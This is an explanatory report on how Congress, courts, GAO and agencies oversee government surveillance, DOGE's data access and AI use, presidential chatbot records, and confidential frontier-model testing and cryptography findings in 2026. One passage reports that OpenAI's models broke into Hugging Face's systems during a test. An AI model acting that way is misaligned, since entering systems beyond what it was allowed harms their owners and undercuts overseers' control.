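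The FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 percent complied with the rules, according to a government privacy board's report described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. The Brennan Center replies that nobody audited the searches made with the filtering tool, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Both could be right, because the new rules may have deterred unnecessary searches while agents made others that were not counted.

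### The surveillance court and its advisers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. About once a year, it reviews the Section 702 procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and making queries, and decides whether they comply with the law and the Constitution. It does not approve individual targets under Section 702.

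The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears mainly from government lawyers, since the people under surveillance do not know about it. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint outside advisers with security clearances, called *amici curiae*. Some argue for privacy and others explain technology. A 2024 law requires the court to appoint an adviser for the yearly Section 702 review unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. An adviser who understands language models could ask whether a tool only labels messages or also draws conclusions about people. But advisers cannot investigate an agency on their own, so they depend on the government to describe its tools fully.

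A bill introduced by Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, would give the advisers a larger role and require the Justice Department to audit the FBI's queries every 180 days, according to congress.wiki (2026).

The court's most recent yearly review shows that it can find violations and act on them. According to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the court issued a classified opinion dated March 17, 2026, that let the program continue for a year but barred agencies from using filtering tools to examine the messages of specific people in contact with foreigners. The administration reportedly appealed. It is not publicly known whether the opinion discusses language models.

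Congress received the opinion in April. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a public version within 15 days, according to *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Sen. Wyden's office. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the administration had missed the deadline and that the opinion described "serious abuses". He left a classified summary for senators to read before they voted. The previous year's opinion was from March 2025, and ODNI (2025), the intelligence director's office, did not release a redacted version until that September.

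Members of Congress, but not most voters, could therefore learn about the violations in time to act. The expiration of Section 702 was also a weaker penalty than it appeared, because the court's one-year approval remained in force.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-seat federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Its members can read classified files and publish their findings, but they cannot order an agency to change anything.

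In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Two of the former members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

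The board still publishes reports, and the FBI figures come from its 2026 review of Section 702. But the removals changed which views it represents. In 2023, its three Democrats recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' messages, and its two Republicans disagreed.

### A bill to disclose AI with access to FISA data

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced *S. 4402* on April 27, 2026. The bill would require the government to disclose which AI systems can read raw FISA data, meaning data from which agencies have not yet removed or masked Americans' information. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

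The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence would have 120 days to report on every such system, including:

- its purpose, its developer and the data used to train it;
- how the agency tests it and how people review its work;
- when it gained access to FISA data, and what other data it uses;
- whether the surveillance court has ruled on it.

The report would go to the intelligence and judiciary committees and to the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeals court. The public would get an unclassified version. Before giving any future AI system access, the two officials would have to notify the same recipients and assess whether the use would be legal.

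The question about other data is especially useful because the answer could reveal that a system combines intercepted messages with purchased records. The advance notice would also help the court, which cannot ask about a tool it does not know exists. But the bill would not cover a system that used only purchased data or messages collected under Executive Order 12333. It does not specify when a model's reading counts as a query or require agencies to keep the model's answers. It is unclear whether a new version of an approved model would need a new notice, which matters because developers release new versions every few months.

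### Speed and the existing procedures

Supporters credit Section 702 with foiling terrorist plots and catching spies. The government has said it helped stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. AI could make the program more useful, since a model can read thousands of messages in several languages in minutes and may find a warning among them. When the law was about to expire, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, both Republicans, warned of a "potential significant gap in foreign intelligence collection".

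Agencies can also argue that the existing procedures already apply to AI. An analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose whether the search uses a keyword or a model, and the court has refused to exempt software that acts on the data by itself. Automation may also protect privacy. The court found that an NSA system for sorting messages into smaller datasets made analysts less likely to come across Americans' information. More restrictions could also discourage proper searches. The privacy board was concerned that recent reforms had made FBI agents reluctant to run them.

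These are good reasons to let agencies use the models, but they do not show that the procedures still work. The filtering tools were subject to the same procedures, and agencies still used them in ways that the court reportedly rejected. Mistakes are also hard to detect. As Patel points out, if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack happens, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack. Patel wants Congress to require agencies to show that the limits on keeping data, unmasking names and searching for Americans still work with language models.

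The best-known reform would require a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's messages. *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Lofgren's office, presents it as a way to end "backdoor" searches. If the requirement applied only when an analyst's query identified an American, an analyst could ask a model a question that named nobody and receive an answer drawn from Americans' messages without a warrant. Congress could instead require a warrant whenever a model's answer drew on an American's messages. The agency would then have to work out which people in the database were Americans, which might mean looking more closely at their messages.

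## Congress asks for records: the DOGE audit and the President's chatbot

Congress can ask any executive agency for records, but the majority party in each chamber controls most of the power to compel an answer. Republicans have held both chambers since January 2025, so Democrats asking how the Trump administration uses data and AI have had to rely mostly on persuasion. In September 2026, GAO told a group of them that six agencies had not shown what DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, could do inside their computer systems. A month later, two House Democrats asked President Trump to preserve his conversations with chatbots.

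### What Congress can demand

A committee usually starts with a letter or an invitation to a hearing, which an official can decline. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate chairs often need a committee vote or the agreement of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Ranking members cannot issue subpoenas themselves.

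If an official defies a subpoena, the chamber can hold the official in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. But the department has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold material under a President's claim of executive privilege, the right to keep certain communications confidential. The chamber can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after Trump's first term had ended.

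Private companies have less protection. In September 2026, a House panel subpoenaed the heads of Oracle over the rising cost of a health records system at Veterans Affairs, Nextgov reported. A committee could also demand an AI company's government contracts, usage figures and stored conversations. But the administration might go to court to protect privileged material, and a developer that cannot see how its model is used on a classified network would have little to hand over.

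Congress's control of spending gives it leverage that does not depend on prosecutors. It can bar an agency from spending money on a particular system, or withhold part of the agency's budget until it receives a report. The defense law signed in December 2025 withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the armed services committees received unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. But a spending condition must pass both chambers, and the President can veto it. Congress also has to know about a program before it can attach a condition to it.

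The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones, without waiting for a request. An agency would probably treat a program that uses AI to choose surveillance targets as significant, and a chatbot that summarizes reports as routine. It has to use its own judgment for anything in between.

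Stricter rules apply to covert actions, operations abroad in which the government means to hide its role. The President must approve each one in writing and normally inform both intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit that notice to the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and ranking member of each committee. Within 180 days, the President must either inform the full committees or explain why the limit is still necessary. The eight generally hear such briefings without their staff, so they might have no technical expert to consult when judging a covert cyberattack carried out by AI agents.

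The Gang of Eight exception does not cover openly acknowledged military operations. When troops carry out a raid to kill or capture someone outside a war zone, the Department of Defense must notify the defense committees within 48 hours. Congress can question such a raid but may have no chance to object beforehand.

The minority party can still investigate. In 2025, Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published a report on DOGE's work at three agencies. They drew on whistleblowers, court filings, news stories and staff visits, according to CyberScoop. A 1928 law also lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of the Senate committee, request information from an agency. The D.C. Circuit allowed House members to sue under this law in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision after the members dropped their case. It is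 therefore unclear whether courts would enforce a request. Minority members can also ask GAO to investigate, as they did with DOGE.

### Six agencies and more than 23 systems

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on his first day back in office. The order required agency heads to give DOGE's central staff "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems. Ranking members of several committees and five other Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to find out what DOGE's teams could access and whether they followed security rules.

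GAO's *DOGE* (2026) came out on September 29 after an 18-month audit of six agencies. Four of them reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total for managing contracts, grants, staff and finances. These systems also held personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members were able to view that information or change data.

The table combines GAO's findings with details from FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

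| Agency | Access to systems | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Confirmed various levels of access to eight systems | Showed that six team members had a privacy briefing and four finished security training |
| Education | Said two of six team members had access, without giving the level | Supplied signed rules of behavior for five of the six |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Gave partial information | Showed one background check under way and one from 2017, but would not confirm the outcome of the older one |
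| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Gave partial information | Did not answer |
| Small Business Administration | Did not answer | Did not answer |
| Veterans Affairs | Did not answer | Did not answer |

GAO complained that it could not check whether DOGE had stolen or misused data, but it did not accuse DOGE of doing either. The missing records also matter for AI because an AI agent typically works through an account with its own permissions. If auditors cannot learn whether an account could alter grant payments, they cannot tell what an agent using that account could have done.

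### The agencies' reasons

Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate, according to DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026). NOAA's general counsel told GAO that it could not conduct an audit at a ranking member's request. The SEC similarly argued that only a committee or its chair may request one, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Agencies Let DOGE Into the Building* (2026), a blog post about the audit.

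NOAA and the SEC have a point about who can require GAO to act. The U.S. Code requires GAO to evaluate a program when a committee with jurisdiction requests it, and does not mention ranking members. But the Code also lets GAO evaluate programs on its own initiative, and GAO's right to agency records does not depend on who asked for the audit. GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" for the work.

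The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Department of Education and the SEC gave other reasons, including pending lawsuits and the sensitivity of the information. These are reasonable concerns, since several plaintiffs were suing over DOGE's access to data and would have wanted the same documents. GAO answered that it keeps such information at the same level of confidentiality required of the agency head, and that it had routinely obtained similar records for earlier audits.

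The bureau also complained of an "undue burden on its operations". That objection may be fair for some requests, but others were small. For example, GAO repeatedly asked Education for one missing document, the rules of behavior signed by the sixth team member.

GAO got useful results from a Treasury bureau that cooperated. In April 2026, it reported that the bureau had given DOGE broad access to three payment systems without fully applying its own security controls, and that one DOGE team member had failed to protect information properly. GAO made six recommendations, including a tool to block unencrypted payment data from leaving the network. The bureau agreed with three and had carried out none by September.

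GAO's April 2026 review of the National Labor Relations Board found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the human resources systems they asked to access. But the review covered only April 16 to July 25, 2025, and a whistleblower had complained to Congress two days before that period began. GAO did not want to overlap with an investigation by the board's inspector general, according to the Daily Herald. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) excerpts a later Wired report, which said the agency had deleted records that would have shown whether DOGE had entered sensitive systems.

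### What GAO can do when an agency refuses

GAO can go to court for records, in three steps:

1. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, sends the agency head a written request. The agency head has 20 days to answer and must explain any refusal.
2. If the agency still withholds the records, the Comptroller General can file a report with the President, the OMB director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
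3. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can ask a federal court in Washington to order the agency to produce the records.

GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that certain other laws specifically protect. The President or the OMB director can also block a suit over internal deliberations or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. The Daily Herald reported that the current OMB director, Russell Vought, has questioned whether GAO should exist.

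Under their own rules, intelligence agencies should generally cooperate with GAO, but usually not on core intelligence work, whose oversight they leave to the intelligence committees. GAO could therefore examine how an intelligence agency hires AI specialists, but would probably not see the prompts analysts use to search intercepted messages. The contract, grant and personnel systems in the DOGE audit have little to do with foreign intelligence, so the six agencies would have a weak case for invoking that limit.

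A lawsuit would still be risky. In 2002, Judge John Bates dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General lacked standing to sue. He noted that neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit. GAO did not appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 reaffirming GAO's right to sue, but a court might hesitate to decide a dispute between Congress and the executive branch. GAO does not appear to have sued any of the six agencies by early December.

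GAO has also been without a permanent head since Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. A commission of congressional leaders suggests candidates, the President nominates one, and the Senate votes. The commission's last search took more than a year. In November 2026, the outgoing Congress gave members 24 hours to find candidates, a process top Democrats called a "sham", according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026). The choice could affect whether GAO sues, because its head, the Comptroller General, makes that decision.

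### DOGE's use of AI

GAO's audit covered access to systems, so it did not examine which AI tools DOGE used. The best evidence of DOGE's AI use is the record from the humanities grants lawsuit, which includes a DOGE employee's prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

News organizations have described other uses, three of them at agencies in GAO's audit:

- ProPublica obtained the code of an AI tool that a DOGE engineer wrote to find Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and labeled more than 2,000 of them "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. It valued some contracts at $34 million that were really worth about $35,000. The engineer acknowledged mistakes but said people would review the list.
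- The Washington Post reported that DOGE staff had fed sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending to cut. Its sources were people familiar with the work.
- The Washington Post also described an AI tool for choosing federal regulations to repeal. According to an internal presentation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used the tool to write all of its proposed repeals.

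ProPublica's account is the strongest of these because its reporters could read the code and the instructions in it. Answers to GAO's questions could have helped test the other two accounts, since records of which systems DOGE staff could open would at least show what data they could give a model. The Education Department and the bureau only partly answered those questions, and Veterans Affairs did not answer them.

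To find out whether DOGE staff knew the rules on keeping records, GAO also asked the White House and 25 agencies about people who had worked for DOGE from White House offices. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that the White House said these employees had taken records training, but it would not give GAO proof. GAO confirmed that 18 people had completed the training, according to MeriTalk. The true number may be higher, because the White House and 10 agencies had supplied incomplete records or none. Someone without the training might delete a chat history without realizing that the law protects it.

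### The President's conversations with Grok

On October 1, 2026, TIME described a December 2025 meeting between Trump and Elon Musk in the Oval Office. An official who was there said Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. In January 2026, Trump ordered the operation that captured him.

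Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays officials' accounts that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. But The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that there is no evidence Grok's answer decided the operation. Maduro's unpopularity was well known, and a President planning a raid would normally have intelligence assessments on the same question.

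Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump on October 28 to ask whether he had really been seeking Grok's advice on official duties (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They also told him to preserve all prompts that he, his staff or his White House advisers had submitted to chatbots for official work, along with the answers.

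They also requested a closed-door briefing by November 11. Wilkinson reported that they wanted it to cover the White House's rules for keeping chats, contracts with AI companies, security measures, any past incidents, limits on entering classified information, and who outside the White House could see the conversations.

Raskin and Garcia gave three reasons for concern. First, Trump had consulted an error-prone chatbot, but not Congress, about Venezuela. They cited the near-boarding of a Chinese ship and the strike on an Iranian school as examples of the danger, although AI's role in the strike is disputed. Second, a President who discusses a planned operation with a commercial chatbot may reveal it to outsiders. Third, a chatbot's owner can change its answers to suit the owner's interests. They noted that Musk has large business interests in China, which supported Maduro.

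The second concern depends on facts the White House could easily supply, such as whose account and device Trump used and whether the company kept the text. The third would be harder to investigate. A single answer about Venezuela is weak evidence of whether someone had adjusted Grok, so investigators would also need the company's instructions to the model at the time and a copy of that version to test.

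### Are prompts presidential records?

Raskin and Garcia based their demand on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. Under the act, the government owns a President's official records, including material that the President or White House advisers create or receive during activities that "relate to or have an effect upon" the President's official duties.

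Agencies follow a different law, the Federal Records Act. Under the National Archives' guidance for agencies, a chat may not be a record if nobody relies on it, shares it or saves it for official business. The presidential test is broader. A question about how Venezuelans would react to a military operation relates to the President's duties even if he ignored the answer. Some questions about Trump's legacy might count as personal, for example if he only wanted help with a private memoir.

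The case that these conversations are presidential records is therefore strong, but preserving them is harder. If Trump typed on Musk's phone, the only copy may be in Musk's account or on xAI's servers. A 2014 amendment requires White House staff who use a private messaging account for official business to copy their messages to an official account within 20 days. But it covers messages "between individuals", which probably excludes conversations with a chatbot. The general duty to preserve presidential records would still apply.

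The law also lets a sitting President dispose of records that no longer have administrative, historical or evidentiary value, after getting the written views of the Archivist, who heads the National Archives. Courts have been reluctant to supervise a President's day-to-day decisions about records.

The administration's broader position is that the Presidential Records Act does not bind the President. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional. The White House issued a memorandum on its records policy the next day. Schiff (2026) and other senators warned in a letter to the White House counsel that staff would "unlawfully destroy important records" as a result. *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy* (Bruggeman and Charalambous, 2026) describes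 the senators' objections.

The American Historical Association sued, and the case went to Judge Bates, who had dismissed GAO's suit in 2002. The government lost, at least in part, and appealed. In August, 106 Members of Congress (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold Bates's decision. The court scheduled arguments for October 16, but it is unclear whether the judges have ruled.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar constitutional challenge in 1977, when it upheld a 1974 law that gave the government control of Richard Nixon's papers. Until Nixon, Presidents had treated their papers as their own property. The administration can respond that the 1974 law dealt with one former President who had made a deal that would have allowed his tapes to be destroyed, while the current law applies to every President in office.

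After Raskin and Garcia published their letter, an administration official told TIME that the White House preserves "all required records" in accordance with the law. But the administration disputes whether the law can require the President to keep any records, so the statement does not clarify much about which ones are preserved. The White House does not appear to have said publicly whether it gave the briefing.

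A watchdog group's separate lawsuit seeking records about DOGE could make some of them public. On October 13, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026).

### The case for keeping deliberations private

Presidents need to discuss bad ideas in order to reject them. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized that advisers may give less candid advice if they expect the public to read it. The Court allowed Presidents to keep such communications private in many cases, but ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial.

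This reasoning only partly applies to chatbots. Grok will not soften its advice just because a congressional committee might read it later. But the President might avoid asking a useful question, such as how many American soldiers could die in a raid, if opponents could publish the prompt during the next campaign. A long chat may also reveal more about a President's thinking than a formal memo, since people often ask chatbots questions they would hesitate to ask their staff.

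Secrecy matters even more before a military operation. Administration officials said they did not tell Congress about the Maduro raid in advance because they feared leaks that could endanger troops. Even after a raid, an enemy could learn what the military did not know by reading the questions planners had asked a model.

These are good arguments for limiting who can read the conversations, but they do not justify deleting them. The Presidential Records Act already lets a President restrict access to confidential advice and properly classified material for up to 12 years after leaving office, although Congress and the courts can sometimes obtain records sooner. Saving a chat on a secure government system exposes it to few people. Deleting it would prevent even a later President from learning whether bad information from a model had led to a war.

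### What the November elections can change

The November 2026 elections determined who controls committees in the Congress that begins on January 3, 2027. Before the vote, Cortellessa reported that Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. As chairs, they could turn their request to the White House into a subpoena and also subpoena xAI.

A request from a committee chair would also remove the main objection that NOAA and the SEC raised to GAO's audit. If GAO then had to sue, the committee's support would address one of the weaknesses that Judge Bates identified in 2002. The agencies could still object on the grounds of litigation, confidentiality and burden.

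A new House majority could not pass a records law without the Senate, or override a veto without two-thirds of both chambers. The Justice Department would still decide whether to prosecute officials for contempt. A fight over the President's chats could easily last until his term ends in January 2029, so preserving them is more urgent than disclosing them.

Members of the President's party can use the same powers, though investigating a company is politically easier for them than investigating a President of their own party. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was leading an investigation of OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

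### Reports that the law already requires

Congress also writes reporting requirements into the defense and intelligence laws it passes almost every year, so it does not have to rely on individual requests. The table lists the main recent reporting requirements on military AI.

| Defense law | What the Secretary of Defense must tell the defense committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Changes to Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons | Within 30 days of the change |
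| Fiscal year 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026 | Waivers of the directive's review for autonomous weapons | After a waiver |
| Fiscal year 2026 | How the department is protecting its AI systems against attack and tampering | 2026 |
| Fiscal year 2026 | Findings of a committee on future AI, including systems that could match or exceed human abilities | By January 31, 2027 |

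The committees could learn from these reports what the department has declined to say in public, such as whether any weapon has gone through the directive's review. They do not have to publish what they receive. If a member learns from a classified report that the department has waived the review for a new drone, the member may be unable to explain to voters why that matters.

The 2026 law also created a team inside the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models. Its work could eventually give committees better information about a model than a contractor's description. The intelligence law that Congress passed in the same package requires agencies to set standards for testing and buying AI, and bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from their systems. The committees depend mostly on the agencies' general duty to keep them informed to learn how analysts use AI.

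Most of the duties in the table concern weapons, security or long-term planning. None requires the department to report how often analysts put a model's mistake into an intelligence report, so they would not cover the false report about the Chinese ship. A Senate bill would separately require a report on AI systems that can read data collected under surveillance law.

The main reporting duty for civilian agencies is the public inventory of AI uses. Congress required it in a 2022 law, so the White House cannot abolish it on its own. But the requirement lasts five years and will expire around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

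### Who in Congress can understand the records

Congress once had its own technical advisers. The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear weapons to computer security before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Supporters of the closure said the office worked too slowly and duplicated work done elsewhere. House committees also cut about a third of their staff that year.

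GAO has since filled part of the gap. In 2019 it created a science and technology team, which soon grew to more than 100 people. Committees can ask GAO to explain a technology or examine how an agency uses it. The Congressional Research Service also writes background reports, and fellowship programs place technical experts in congressional offices for about a year. The executive branch still has far more specialists than Congress, and AI companies have more than either.

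A few members know the subject well. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, studied computer science. In September 2026, both joined eight other representatives from the two parties in asking House leaders to immediately take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency. They pointed to dozens of existing bipartisan bills. The House was about to recess until after the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson had canceled the last day of votes.

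A lack of expertise was not the main obstacle for the requests in these two cases. Any committee lawyer can read a President's question about Venezuela or check whether six people signed a security form. Technical staff would matter more if an agency handed over millions of log entries from AI agents, because someone would have to work out which entries recorded a decision and whether the agency had left any out.

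## Government access to models and findings the public does not have

Agencies can now examine some frontier models weeks before the public can use them. They also hear about discoveries that AI companies do not publish, such as weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Most of this access depends on voluntary cooperation, so overseers may have no regulation or contract to review.

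### The confidential testing framework

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework for working with the developers of such models.

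According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners". A draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. These partners then get early access to help secure critical infrastructure. For example, if a model could find unknown flaws in power station software, electricity companies could use it to fix them before criminals had the same model.

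On August 4, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials in Washington to review a draft of the framework. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The public can therefore read the order but not the terms the companies and the government agreed to under it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such important technology with rules that were secret and voluntary.

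The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created one anyway, citing mainly how officials treated new models that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic | The Commerce Department applied export controls to the Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security |
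| June 26 | OpenAI | At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners; the broad release followed on July 9 |
| July 21 | Google | The company said it had let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release |

OpenAI did not have to agree to the limited release, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But the delay was short, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials can make such decisions without published standards or court review. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unnamed models and that the NSA's scrutiny was "like a secret regulatory regime".

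No outside body is publicly known to receive the framework automatically. The inspectors general for the three agencies can demand records about it, although some agency heads can stop reviews that involve national security. Congressional committees can request or subpoena the framework, and several senators have written to the administration with questions. The NSA must keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it might treat testing a company's model as cybersecurity work instead. A developer could sue over a forced delay, but the same government would review its next model, and a developer that had agreed to the delay would have little to challenge.

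The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, as an early attempt to address some of these problems. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

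Testing can also produce findings that an agency can use. An NSA tester who asks a new model to attack a common email program may get a list of real flaws, which the agency could report to the manufacturer or exploit for spying. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to adopt new models quickly, which gives them another reason to want early access. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it limits what agencies may do with a model during the 30 days.

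### The testing center and the White House

The Commerce Department has a testing unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration created it under another name, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. CAISSI evaluates what advanced models can do and how safe they are. It used to publish some of its findings, which let outsiders compare a company's claims with the government's tests. It had stopped publishing them by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why.

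The center is small for this job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has since also been its acting director.

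The article, published on November 8, also reported that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months before. Together the accounts are fairly good evidence that control was shifting to the White House, but neither establishes the formal arrangement.

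A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. In its statement, it instead cited the President's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science council.

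Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, but the article gives no example. The article calls CAISI an independent division, but its independence was always limited because the Commerce Secretary, who oversees it, also answers to the President. Moving closer to the White House could help the center because a warning about a dangerous model would reach people able to act on it. Some supporters also hope the move would bring more money.

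The move could still make the center's work harder to check. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and a superior removes the finding from the final report. While the work stays in the Commerce Department, the department's inspector general can demand the drafts and compare them. The White House has no inspector general, and if the tester raises the problem in a call with a White House aide, there may be no draft to compare.

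Congress still has some access to unpublished findings. GAO has a legal right to CAISI's records, and committees can question Kratsios and Cairncross, who both hold Senate-confirmed posts. But no publicly known rule requires anyone to send Congress test results routinely. This mattered less when the reports were published, because members could read them.

### The request to pause cryptography research

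Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. In the widely used RSA system, a computer multiplies two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover those primes from their product in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could recover them, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" systems based on different mathematics.

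AI companies at first published what their models found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30, the company published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum systems, after showing it to the government and outside cryptographers.

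Other discoveries stayed private. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), only a small team coordinating closely with the agency would do any further research. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

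The government had already given a partial warning on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Its guidance listed several encryption methods for them to find and remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not confirm that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

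In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They said they promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule.

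They did not mention the request or announce a pause. They defended testing models for these abilities before release, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

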